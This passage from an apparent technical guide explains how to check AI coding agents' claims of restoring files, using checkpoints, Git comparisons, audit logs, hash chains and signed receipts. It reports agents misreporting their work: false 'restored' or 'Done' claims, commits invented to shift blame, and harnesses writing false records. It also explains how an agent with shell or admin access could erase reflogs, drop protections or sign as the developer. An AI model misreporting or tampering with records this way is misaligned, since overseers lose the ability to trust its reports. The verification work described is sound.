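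Files that the agent has also changed with an editing tool are an exception. A rewind can undo shell changes to these files, according to Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code. The guide also says that rewinding skips linked files. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through such links, so undoing a change could alter a file stored somewhere else. Current versions warn how many files were skipped. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to reverse the edits to those files or reversing them by hand, and either result needs its own check.

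Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the last checkpoint. After that, an agent may be right that a checkpoint can't restore a file, but Git or a backup may still have a copy.

Some rollback features don't cover changes made by shell commands, which is a serious omission. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues attributed 65% of the damage in their 290 reports to shell commands. Of the six tools whose rollback they compared, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot covered only changes made with built-in tools, and Codex had no rollback feature.

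Google's *Checkpointing* says that Gemini CLI instead saves the complete project in a separate "shadow" Git repository, which leaves the project's own Git history alone. A restore can therefore bring back a file that a shell command deleted, if an earlier checkpoint included it. But the page's two examples of tools that trigger a checkpoint are both file editors, so a shell command may not trigger one, and work done since the last checkpoint could be lost.

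Other tools take checkpoints around shell commands too. Nous Research's *checkpoints and rollback*, the documentation for the Hermes agent, shows an example checkpoint taken just before a `sed -i` command, which edits a file in place. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cline saves the whole workspace after shell commands as well as edits, but that Hermes leaves files larger than 10 MB out of its checkpoints.

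A Replit rollback returns the development database to the checkpoint only if the user selects "Database" under the additional rollback options, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. The production database has its own point-in-time restore, which reaches back 7 days on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. Restoring the production database doesn't restore the app's code.

### A wiped file in Cursor

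In September 2025, a Cursor user on Windows reported in *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints* that an agent running GPT-5 had wiped a file. According to the user, the change did not appear in the chat, and the contents could be recovered only with Git, not with the "Restore Checkpoint" button. Another user said that GPT-5-mini had erased the project's main source file without detecting the loss, and did it again on later attempts.

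The thread closed without an explanation. The first user thought it was a rare random error and could not give specific steps when someone tried to reproduce it. A write that bypassed Cursor's normal editing tool would fit the description, but nobody confirmed that. Neither the chat nor the checkpoint recorded the change, so comparing them would not have revealed it, but looking at the file would have.

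The editor's own file history may not include an agent's changes. According to a reply in *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry*, this history depends on save events in the editor, which some agent edits bypass. *Restore Checkpoint not an option* reports that the restore button doesn't appear in cloud sessions because the changes happen on a remote machine.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues concluded from their reports that the filesystem, not the agent, should record changes and make them reversible. They built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's disk. YoloFS records a deletion the same way whether the agent used an editing tool, `rm` or a Python script.

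YoloFS first puts every change in a staging area. When an agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS copies the file there and applies the change to the copy. When an agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent in the agent's view and leaves the original on the disk. The agent sees the changed project and can keep working. At the end, the user gets a list of created, modified, deleted and renamed files, and only the user can commit the changes to the real disk or abort them. Until the user commits, the original files are intact, and anyone can compare them with the agent's version.

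By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. To take a snapshot, it writes a marker in a journal. If the agent later changes a staged file, YoloFS saves the new version separately. When the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can go forward again if it went back by mistake. In other systems, restoring an earlier state can destroy this evidence. ZFS, a filesystem with built-in snapshots, discards everything after the snapshot when it rolls back. A Cursor user reported in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* (2025) that a restore could not be undone, although the dialog included the words "you can always undo this later".

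The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs with no source code. The researchers ran Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and did not tell the agents to look for damage.

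| Agent | Outcome in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Noticed and undid the damage in 8, left it staged in 3 |
| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10, asked the user first in 1 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |
| Copilot | Did the damage in 10, asked the user first in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |

Codex's requests named the command but not its effects, so a user might well have approved them.

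In one of the eight successes, the agent saw that a code style checker had deleted two files, called this unusual for such a tool, and restored the previous snapshot. In the other three tasks, it also saw the changes but assumed they were part of the task. A deployment script had deleted the source folder after copying it, an installer had overwritten settings with production defaults, and another program had reset two settings files. YoloFS still kept these changes off the real disk, but the files would have survived only if the user had read the list and objected.

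The same model did much better when it received a list of changed files and a way to undo the changes, although the test can't separate the effects of the two. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. A real build can change thousands of files, and a deletion would be easier to miss in a list that long.

In other tests, on 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. But YoloFS covers only files, so it can't hold back a payment or a change to a remote database.

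### Rewinding the agent and its programs

An agent's state also includes its conversation and running programs. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns the project folder and the conversation to the same checkpoint and adds a note on what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt. On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% without rewinding to 87.8% with it. Rewinding the conversation but not the files lowered the rate to 43.9%.

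One task included six deliberately faulty image files that had to stay unchanged. An agent without AgentRewind overwrote them with valid images, then made new faulty files. The software correctly rejected the new files, but their contents did not match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent also overwrote the files, but recovered the originals by returning to the checkpoint before the mistake.

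DeltaBox saves files together with the memory of running programs, so that after a rollback a program doesn't keep using file contents that are no longer on disk. It restores the files first, then resumes the programs from the same saved moment. Dong and colleagues report an average of 1.86 milliseconds per rollback, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two existing systems, so an agent could roll back after almost every step.

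### When restored parts no longer agree

A rollback can restore everything it saved and still leave the system in a combination of states that never existed before. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that fixes a security flaw, runs the tests and notes in its conversation that they passed. If a rollback then undoes the fix but keeps the conversation, the agent may rely on that note and submit the flawed version as tested. The agent would believe its report, and the log would contain a real test result. Claude Code's option to restore code while keeping the conversation can create the same mismatch, so the tests need to run again after such a restore.

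Wu and colleagues tested how common mismatches are. They completed 1,735 task runs on five agent systems, restored a random checkpoint from each run, and looked for five kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch after the restore | Runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint had left out part of the system's own state | 67.2% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside the system had changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
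| Repeating the later steps gave a different result | 67.7% |
| An external effect remained, but the agent's record of it was gone | 2.3% |

These figures count mismatches that could affect a task, not cases of harm. E2B, which saves both the files and the memory of a whole virtual machine, had none of the mismatches in the first two rows. It still had the other three, because no local snapshot covers anything outside the machine. The 2.3% is low mainly because few of the tasks sent messages, made payments or changed anything else outside it.

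The researchers therefore built 96 workflows around such actions and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically because the restored agent had no record of it and repeated it. Recovery went wrong in 93 when the record came first, because the agent could skip a payment it had never made. The interruptions were deliberate, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use, but they show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

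Idempotency keys, which prevented duplicates in UndoBench, work only if the repeated request carries the same key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a restored agent writes its request again and may invent a new reference number, so a bank treats it as a new payment. In their simulation, all 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 without one did. They propose keeping a record of irreversible actions outside the agent and comparing new requests with it after a restore, but have not built this system. A simpler precaution is for the harness to create the key and store it where a rollback can't erase it.

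The agent's memory can also retain traces of abandoned work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of the cache in which a model's server keeps calculations from earlier text. Leftover data from a canceled attempt changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the canceled text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

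After any rollback, the place to check whether a payment went out is the payment provider's records, not the agent's restored memory.

### Backups and test restores

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the live database's data folder while trying to repair a copy of the database. GitLab had several kinds of backup protection, but most turned out to be useless. The daily backup program was meant for an older version of PostgreSQL and had been failing. Staff never received the emails about the failures because the mail system rejected them. GitLab also hadn't turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers.

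GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for a test system. In its published review, GitLab estimated that the loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Before that day, staff could have said in good faith that the company had daily backups, but anyone who tried to restore one would have found that there were none.

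Someone has to restore a backup to test it, because a backup schedule only lists what should happen, and a recent backup file is evidence only that a program wrote something. The tester restores the backup to a separate place, so that the live system is not affected, and compares the result with a manifest or row hashes from the time of the backup. Starting the application on the restored data can then reveal settings or keys that the backup left out. The test also shows how long a restore takes.

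When an agent says "I made a backup first" before a risky change, restoring a single file from that backup takes a minute and can reveal an empty archive or a wrong path, though only a full restore shows that the backup is complete. The best time to test the backup is before the change, while the original still exists for comparison.

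## Version-control history as evidence

Most software projects already have a Git history that goes back further than any tool's checkpoints. A user can compare a supposedly reverted file with any committed version of it. Choosing the right command is difficult because several Git commands can print nothing even when an unwanted change is still there.

### How Git identifies a version

Git stores a project as three main kinds of object. As Git's documentation explains, the name of each object is a hash of its contents:

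- A blob holds the contents of one file, without the file's name.
- A tree represents a folder. For each item, it lists the name, the type, a mode (a few permission settings) and the hash of the item's own blob or tree.
- A commit holds the hash of the project's top-level tree and the hash of the commit before it, along with an author, a date and a message.

Git normally uses SHA-1, which gives 40 hexadecimal digits. Git adds a short header before hashing, so a blob's name won't match what `sha1sum` prints for the same file.

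The hash of a Git tree depends on every hash inside it, so two commits with the same tree hash contain the same tracked files with the same contents. This gives a quick test of a committed revert. Suppose commit a41c is good, the agent's next commit breaks a file, and a third commit, 7d02, is supposed to undo the damage. The two commit hashes differ regardless, because the commits have different dates and parents. But if the revert is exact, `git rev-parse a41c^{tree}` and `git rev-parse 7d02^{tree}` print the same hash. If they don't, `git diff a41c 7d02` lists the differences.

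A matching tree hash covers less than a manifest can. Git's file modes record only whether a file is ordinary, executable or a symbolic link, so the hash would change if a script lost its permission to run, but not if a private key became readable by other users. The tree also leaves out empty folders and the markers of an unfinished merge. Like MD5, SHA-1 is vulnerable to deliberate tampering, but accidental matches aren't a concern.

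### What each command compares

A tracked file can exist in three versions at once: one in the latest commit (which Git calls HEAD), one in the staging area, and one on disk. The table's descriptions of the forms of `git diff` are based on Git's manual.

| Command | What it compares or lists | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Files on disk with the staging area, and the staging area with HEAD; also lists untracked files | Committed changes, ignored files |
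| `git diff` | Files on disk with the staging area | Staged and committed changes, untracked files |
| `git diff --cached` | The staging area with HEAD | Unstaged and committed changes |
| `git diff HEAD` | Files on disk with HEAD | Committed changes, untracked files |
| `git diff a41c` | Files on disk with commit a41c | Untracked files |
| `git status --ignored` | The same as `git status`, plus the names of ignored files | Whether the contents of ignored files changed |
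| `git reflog` | The commits that HEAD has pointed to on this computer | Edits that nobody committed |

Suppose settings.toml sets a timeout of 30 seconds in commit a41c. An agent changes the timeout to 60 seconds and later reports that it has reverted the change.

| What the agent actually did | `git diff` | `git diff --cached` | `git diff HEAD` | `git diff a41c` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the 60 in the file | Shows a change | Empty | Shows a change | Shows a change |
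| Staged the 60 | Empty | Shows a change | Shows a change | Shows a change |
| Committed the 60 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Shows a change |
| Staged the 60, then put 30 back on disk | Shows a change | Shows a change | Empty | Empty |

Once the agent has committed the 60, `git status` also reports a clean project, and only the comparison with a41c shows the change. This is probably common, because in the recorded sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, an agent's last action before replying was most often a Git command, such as a commit or a push.

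In the last row, the file on disk is correct, but the next ordinary commit will bring the 60 back. `git status` shows this by listing the file twice, as staged and as changed since staging.

A sound test of tracked files is to run both `git diff a41c` and `git status`, where `a41c` is a commit hash the user wrote down before the agent started. HEAD is a poor substitute for that hash because it moves when the agent makes a commit.

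Small variations in the command can also empty the output. With a path added, the comparison covers only that path, so `git diff a41c -- src/` does not show changes to a settings file outside `src`. With three dots, `git diff A...B` compares B with the latest common ancestor of A and B, according to the manual. If an agent runs `git diff HEAD...a41c`, and a41c is an earlier commit on the same branch, the common ancestor is a41c. Git then compares a41c with itself, so the output is empty whatever the agent has done since.

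Git's `assume-unchanged` setting stops it from checking a particular file for edits, so even a comparison with a specific commit, such as `git diff a41c`, can miss a change on disk. `git ls-files -v` marks files that have this setting with a lowercase letter.

### What Git does not track

Git compares only files that somebody has added to it. Projects are usually set up so that Git ignores build output and files with passwords and local settings, such as `.env`. If an agent overwrites `.env`, every `git diff` in the table will still be empty. `git status --ignored` shows that the file exists, but not whether its contents are correct. To check these files, the user needs a manifest or a backup.

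Uncommitted work is lost more often, because the usual commands for undoing an agent's edits also discard the user's. `git restore` replaces files on disk with their staged versions, and `git reset --hard` resets both the files on disk and the staging area to a commit. After a hard reset, comparing the project with that commit shows no differences, so the project looks restored even if the user has lost an afternoon's edits. A hard reset leaves an entry in the reflog, but `git restore` doesn't. If everything is committed to a temporary branch before the agent starts, the restored files can be checked against the user's unfinished work too.

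An agent may be wrong to say that uncommitted edits are gone. Git stores a file's contents as a blob when someone stages the file, before any commit. If the user had staged the edits, `git fsck --lost-found` can usually find the blobs, though without file names, until Git's cleanup removes them, which by default takes at least two weeks. The agent may also have stashed the edits, in which case `git stash list` shows the stash. Edits that nobody staged, stashed or committed were never in Git.

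Databases and running services are outside Git as well. A project may keep a migration, a script that changes the structure of its database, under version control. Reverting the script restores only its text, so if the agent has already run it, the database keeps its new structure. A running service may likewise still use the 60-second timeout it loaded at startup.

### Branches and deployed versions

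A branch is a movable label for a commit, and a new commit moves only the branch it is made on. A revert on one branch therefore leaves the faulty version in place on any other branch that has it. A similar problem arose when an agent pushed its work to the wrong branch and reported "Done".

`git branch --contains 7d02` lists the local branches that include the reverting commit. A listed branch may still have the fault, because a later commit may have brought it back. The command can also miss a good repair, because copying a commit to another branch gives the copy a new hash. Comparing the file itself avoids both problems. After `git fetch` updates the local record of what is on the server, `git diff a41c origin/main -- settings.toml` compares the good version with the one on the server's main branch.

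The program that customers use may come from yet another commit. To find out which, a user needs provenance, a record of where a version came from. A build attestation is a signed record of this kind. It commonly uses in-toto, a format for statements about software, and SLSA, a specification for securing the steps by which software is made. The statement lists hashes of the finished files, identifies the system that built them, and can list the Git commit they came from. Checking a deployed fix then takes four steps:

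1. Hash the program file on the server.
2. Find the attestation that lists this hash, and verify its signature.
3. Read the Git commit from the attestation.
4. Compare that commit with the baseline.

A build log that an agent pastes into its report is weaker evidence. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for users of the build tool Bazel, explains that an attestation combines evidence from several systems, none of which can supply the whole statement. The build tool has a record of the work it did, the file store has the hashes, and the service that runs the builds can identify the builder and the source.

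The attestation is also only as reliable as the build system. An earlier version of SLSA stated that "there is no option but to trust the builder". If the agent controls the build machine and its signing key, the attestation adds little evidence beyond the agent's own claim. The attestation does not cover settings or data that the program loads after it starts.

### Authors and signatures

A commit's author is text that Git copies from two settings, `user.name` and `user.email`. Anyone who can run Git can change these settings, and can set the commit's date just as easily. An agent working on a developer's laptop will often commit under the developer's name without any attempt to deceive, so the history can show the developer as the author of a change they never saw.

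A signed commit is harder to forge than an unsigned one. A program signs the commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit hasn't changed since. The signature covers the tree hash, the previous commit, the author line and the message. It ties the commit to a key but doesn't prove who used that key, so an agent that can use the developer's key can make commits with the developer's valid signature.

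Giving the agent its own identity makes it clearer who made each change. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), its cloud agent Copilot appears as the author of its commits, and the person who assigned the task appears as co-author. The agent has also signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). GitHub labels these commits "Verified", meaning that the agent made them and nobody has altered them, but a commit with the message "Revert settings.toml" gets the same label even if the file still contains 60.

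### Session records attached to commits

A commit shows what changed but not how the agent made the change or what it checked afterwards. Several companies now attach a record of the session. GitHub, for example, puts a link to Copilot's session logs in each commit message. The commit's signature protects the link but not the log itself.

Entire's logging tool, which supplied the SWE-chat sessions, stores its records in Git. Danjou's *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, a programmer's look at the code, describes how the tool hooks into both the agent and Git to capture the session as well as the developer's commits. In *The Entire CLI*, Scarlett (2026) writes that a permanent record can include prompts, the transcript, file changes, and line-by-line attribution to the agent or the developer. By default, the tool keeps these records on a separate branch in the same project.

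Such a record could have helped show which explanation for the false report in issue #8549 was right. It might also show that an agent retyped a file instead of retrieving it, so the user would know where to look for errors.

When checking a restoration claim, comparing the files matters more than reading the session log, because the comparison reveals a mismatch and the log helps to explain it. In *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*, Dohmke (2026) calls session logs "the most important artifact in software development", though the company Entire sells services built around such logs.

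Entire's records can also miss restorations. The tool writes a permanent record only when someone commits. If an agent breaks a file and then restores the committed version, there is nothing to commit, so the tool may keep no permanent record of the episode unless the session later produces a commit. Even when sessions did produce commits, Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously match committed lines to a session in only 47.7% of cases, partly because several sessions can contribute to one commit.

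An identifier in the commit message links a commit to its record. Scarlett explains that the identifier doesn't depend on the commit's hash, so it survives when developers rewrite or combine commits. But this also means the identifier alone can't prove that the session produced the commit's current contents, because somebody may have changed them while keeping the message.

According to Entire's documentation, anyone can read the records if the project is public, and Entire's automatic removal of passwords and keys is "best-effort", so some could remain. A team can send the records to a separate private project instead.

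*Everything Is a Commit* (Sang, 2026) presents git-harness, a harness that records what happens between commits. It saves every turn of the conversation and every snapshot of the project as Git objects, separate from the project's own history. A user could then compare the files before and after a repair that nobody committed. The harness can export the whole record as a single file, and did so for all 89 tasks in a benchmark of command-line work. The median share of time spent on Git was 0.55%.

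Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording which lines came from a person and which from an AI model. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the standard's supporters. The standard is less suited to checking restorations, because each record describes ranges of lines that exist in a file, which leaves no obvious place for lines the agent deleted. The draft also lets a record omit the Git commit it refers to, and leaves open what to do when developers rewrite Git history.

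### Rewritten and invented history

An agent can also misreport the history itself. One agent in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection invented commits to shift the blame for a crash. If an agent has only described a commit in its report, running `git cat-file -t` with the claimed hash will show whether that object exists. But an agent can create real commits with any author, date and message. Git's documentation shows how to build a three-commit history by hand with low-level commands, and `git log` displays it like any other history.

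An agent can't practically change an old commit and keep its hash. Each commit also contains the hash of the one before it, so changing one commit changes the hash of every later one. If the user wrote down an old commit's hash, `git merge-base --is-ancestor` can test whether the current branch still descends from that commit. A negative result shows that the branch's history no longer includes the commit, but it doesn't show bad faith, because developers routinely rewrite recent commits to tidy them up.

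The old commits may still be on the computer. The reflog keeps the hashes of commits that are no longer on a branch, by default for at least 30 days, and checking out one of those commits restores its files. However, the reflog exists only on that computer, and an agent with a shell can erase it. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, the agent's script damaged the local Git folder along with the project.

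A reviewer can settle most disputes about what the history was by checking a copy on a server that the agent can't rewrite. From its second level upward, SLSA's *Source*, the part of the specification that deals with source code, requires such a server to record every change to a branch, including when it happened and who made it. The server must also let a protected branch move only to commits that descend from the current one. In Git, that means blocking `git push --force`, the command that replaces a server's history with the sender's.

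The server's record of when it received each commit also helps check for false dates. If a commit is dated Monday but first reached the server on Thursday, the record can't confirm the Monday date. The developer may have waited to push it, or somebody may have written it on Thursday. If the server received a commit before the agent's session began, the agent can't have fabricated it during the session.

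A block on forced pushes depends on permissions. An agent with an administrator's credentials may be able to turn it off, so the agent needs an account without that power. SLSA's guarantees also don't cover commits made before the protection began, and a server may have no such evidence for unprotected branches, where agents often work.

Other copies of the history can help if the server's copy is missing or in doubt. Dohmke points out that every clone of a project contains its complete history, so a colleague's laptop may still hold commits that an agent has removed. SLSA notes that this also makes it difficult for organizations to delete something for legal reasons. The colleague's copy is only as recent as their last fetch, and it won't include anything the user never pushed.

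## Audit logs of what the agent did

An audit log, unlike a Git history, records actions in time order, such as shell commands, database statements and requests to a cloud provider. A user can use the log to check whether and when the agent ran the restore command it described. The log is weaker evidence of what the files contain now.

### Three records of the same session

A session can leave three records of the same events, each from a different writer.

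| Record | Writer | What it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent | What the agent reports doing | Anything the agent omits or never noticed |
| Transcript | The harness | Tool calls and the output they returned | Whatever a script does without printing it |
| System records | The operating system, database or cloud provider | Processes, file writes, statements or requests | The purpose of an action, and events on other systems |

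The agent's summary contains the claim that the user wants to check, so it can't be evidence for that claim. The transcript is better evidence. Smyth and colleagues tested agents' claims against transcripts in OverclaimBench, and FaithDetector also relies on transcripts.

A transcript covers only what passes through the harness. Suppose an agent runs `python3 cleanup.py`, and the script rewrites 40 files and prints "done". The transcript will contain the command and "done", while the operating system can record all 40 writes.

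System records can show that a shell wrote to a file, but not what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that captures both the messages between the harness and the model and the processes and file operations that follow. The program matches the messages to the operations by process ancestry, timing and shared text such as filenames. It slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% on three coding tasks.

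Each system also records only its own part of the events. If an agent on a laptop deletes rows from a remote database, the laptop may record only a network connection. The deletion appears in the database's log if an administrator has turned on statement logging. Logging systems can also lose events under heavy load. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) found that existing systems lost 31% to 98% of events in these conditions, while the paper's own system, Nitro, lost almost none.

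### A restore command that writes to the wrong folder

Suppose an agent deletes the folder /srv/shop/data by mistake and then unpacks a backup of it. In this invented log, an exit code of 0 means the program reported no error.

| No. | Time | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Harness | Ran `rm -r /srv/shop/data`, exit code 0 |
| 2 | 14:03:41 | Harness | Ran `tar -xzf /backup/data.tar.gz`, exit code 0 |
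| 3 | 14:03:41 | Operating system | `tar` created /home/dev/data/orders.csv |
| 4 | 14:03:42 | Operating system | `tar` created /home/dev/data/rates.csv |
| 5 | 14:03:50 | Agent | "I ran the restore, and the data are back." |

The agent ran a restore command successfully, but `tar` unpacks files into the folder where it runs, which was /home/dev, so /srv/shop/data is still missing. The harness did not record where the command ran, so its entries look like a successful restoration. Only the operating system's entries show the wrong path.

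The log confirms the first half of the agent's statement, "I ran the restore". A complete log with no restore in it would refute that half. Searching only for the word `tar` could miss a restore, because an agent can also unpack a backup with a Python script. A search for writes to the damaged folder would find a restore done either way.

The second half, "the data are back", would still be unproven even if `tar` had run in the right folder. The backup could be a month old, or another program could have overwritten the files at 14:10. An ordinary audit log records that a program wrote a file but not what it wrote, though PostgreSQL's recovery log does include the changed data. An audit log could also record each file's hash after a restore, but comparing those hashes with the baseline would be a state check.

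*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log format that records an action separately from its effect. An "execution" field holds the exact command, and an "effects" field holds what followed, such as a return value, an error or a list of changes to the state. In the example, the return value would be 0, which looks like success, but a list of changes would show two new files in /home/dev. The effects field is therefore useful only if the user knows which of these it contains.

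### What a missing entry can prove

Suppose the agent also claims it changed nothing outside the data folder. A single authentic log entry showing a write to /home/dev contradicts the claim, even if half the log is missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the user needs evidence that the log captured every write.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses two possible histories to prove that an agent's log alone can't establish that it wrote only to the data folder. In one, the agent did write only to that folder. In the other, it also deleted a file elsewhere and left the deletion out of its log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who relies on the log alone must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. A reviewer can distinguish the two histories only with a record that neither the agent nor its operator writes.

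A missing entry disproves "I ran the restore" only if the log is complete for the period when the restore would have run. If the operator lost an hour of the log from that period while moving it to new storage, the claim can't be decided either way. Zhao recommends saying so and naming the record that would have settled the question.

Valid signatures on log entries don't show that the log is complete. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The signatures on the three entries would be valid in each case.

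### Hash chains

Even a complete log is poor evidence if somebody could have edited it afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry *i*, *H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose somebody changes the path in entry 3 of the example to /srv/shop/data/orders.csv. This changes *h*₃, and because each hash is part of the input to the next, *h*₄ and *h*₅ change too. A user who saved the original *h*₅ can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

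The saved value is essential because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute *h*₃, *h*₄ and *h*₅ to fit the edit. Some systems add a secret key to the calculation, so that a person who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't recompute these values.

Cutting off the end of a log doesn't require new hashes. Suppose a log ends with a successful restore followed by a second deletion of the same folder. If the last entry is removed, the remaining log is still a valid chain, and it now ends with the restore. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that the shortened log looks the same as one that was always that short. The system's verifier can therefore check the log against a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere.

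Someone other than the operator should control the log's storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that users must still trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only log. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) makes the latest hash available so that it can be copied to storage that blocks later changes. The hash has to be copied often, because a saved hash can't protect records of anything that happened later.

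### Tree-based logs

Checking a long hash chain is slow because the verifier has to process every entry between the one being checked and the last saved hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the entries in a hash tree, like the one that reduces a manifest to a single root. In a log of 80 million events, they could prove that a particular event was present using 3 KB of data, compared with up to 800 MB for a hash chain.

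A log keeps growing, so its root changes with every new entry. An auditor who saved an old root needs proof that the old entries are still there. Suppose the log had three entries when the auditor saved the root, and now has seven. The log server sends five hashes:

- one that covers entries 1 and 2
- one for entry 3
- one for entry 4
- one that covers entries 5 and 6
- one for entry 7

The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both results match the roots the server published, the first three entries haven't changed. The proof stays short for large logs because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree.

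These proofs protect a log only if auditors ask for them. A dishonest server could also show different histories to different auditors, each with valid proofs, so Crosby and Wallach have auditors compare the roots they receive. Nordberg (2014) noted in a mailing-list post, *Auditable logs?*, that the same kind of tree is used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

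### False entries in a valid log

A hash chain can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by making the coding tool aider write false records. In 14 runs it left a reply from the model out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The tool's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

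Ordinary harnesses also leave gaps in their records. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for one call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the gaps hid no file changes, but the record didn't show that anything was missing. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

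Careful reading did not reliably detect tampering in the records. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the best model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each copy, and their majority vote flagged 37% of the altered ones.

A second record, kept by a process outside the harness, worked much better. It logged the model's messages, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers used a program to compare this log with the harness's record. Items found only in the outside log were omissions, and items found only in the harness's record were fabrications or rewrites. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The outside log took up 2.78 times as much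 space as the records it checked.

One of their tests resembles the false message from Cline's editing tool. The researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before the results reached the model or the harness, so the log of the model's messages also contained the false results. The outside process had also recorded each test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. In the `tar` example, an exit code would not expose the misplaced restore, because the command succeeded, but the list of changed files would.

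### Signed records and receipts

Several recent systems sign a receipt for each tool call and compare the agent's claims with the receipts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one in which the harness signs the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, and the number of results. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. In tests on constructed examples, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per response.

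The check on searches could expose some false claims that something is impossible. If an agent lists a backup folder, gets three results and reports that no backups exist, the receipt contradicts the report. But if the agent looked in the wrong folder, the receipt correctly shows zero results and seems to support the false claim that no backups exist. The misplaced `tar` restore would also have a valid receipt.

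*Epistemic Guard* (2026) signs receipts in a separate process and checks claims about changes before the user sees the reply. It distinguishes a call that never ran from one that ran and failed. This distinction is useful after a failed restore because a command that ran may have replaced some files before it stopped.

Signing adds little delay. Agent Flight Recorder adds a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It can publish a root on a blockchain after every 100 events, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. But Bindschaedler and colleagues don't try to ensure that every event reaches the recorder. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call and signs a chained receipt, which adds 0.47 milliseconds per call. The program can detect edits to its own log, but not whether different users have received different versions of the log.

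The operator usually controls the program that signs these receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request sign the receipt instead. Under this protocol, Sello, the service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and posts it to a public log. If an agent claimed that a cloud provider had restored a volume, the owner could look for the provider's receipt. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, and that there is no receipt when an agent doesn't call a service. Restoring a file on the user's own disk would therefore leave no receipt.

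Existing products differ in who signs. According to Figuera, Pipelock signs from a separate process that the operator runs, while Signet lets the server that provides a tool sign its responses with its own key.

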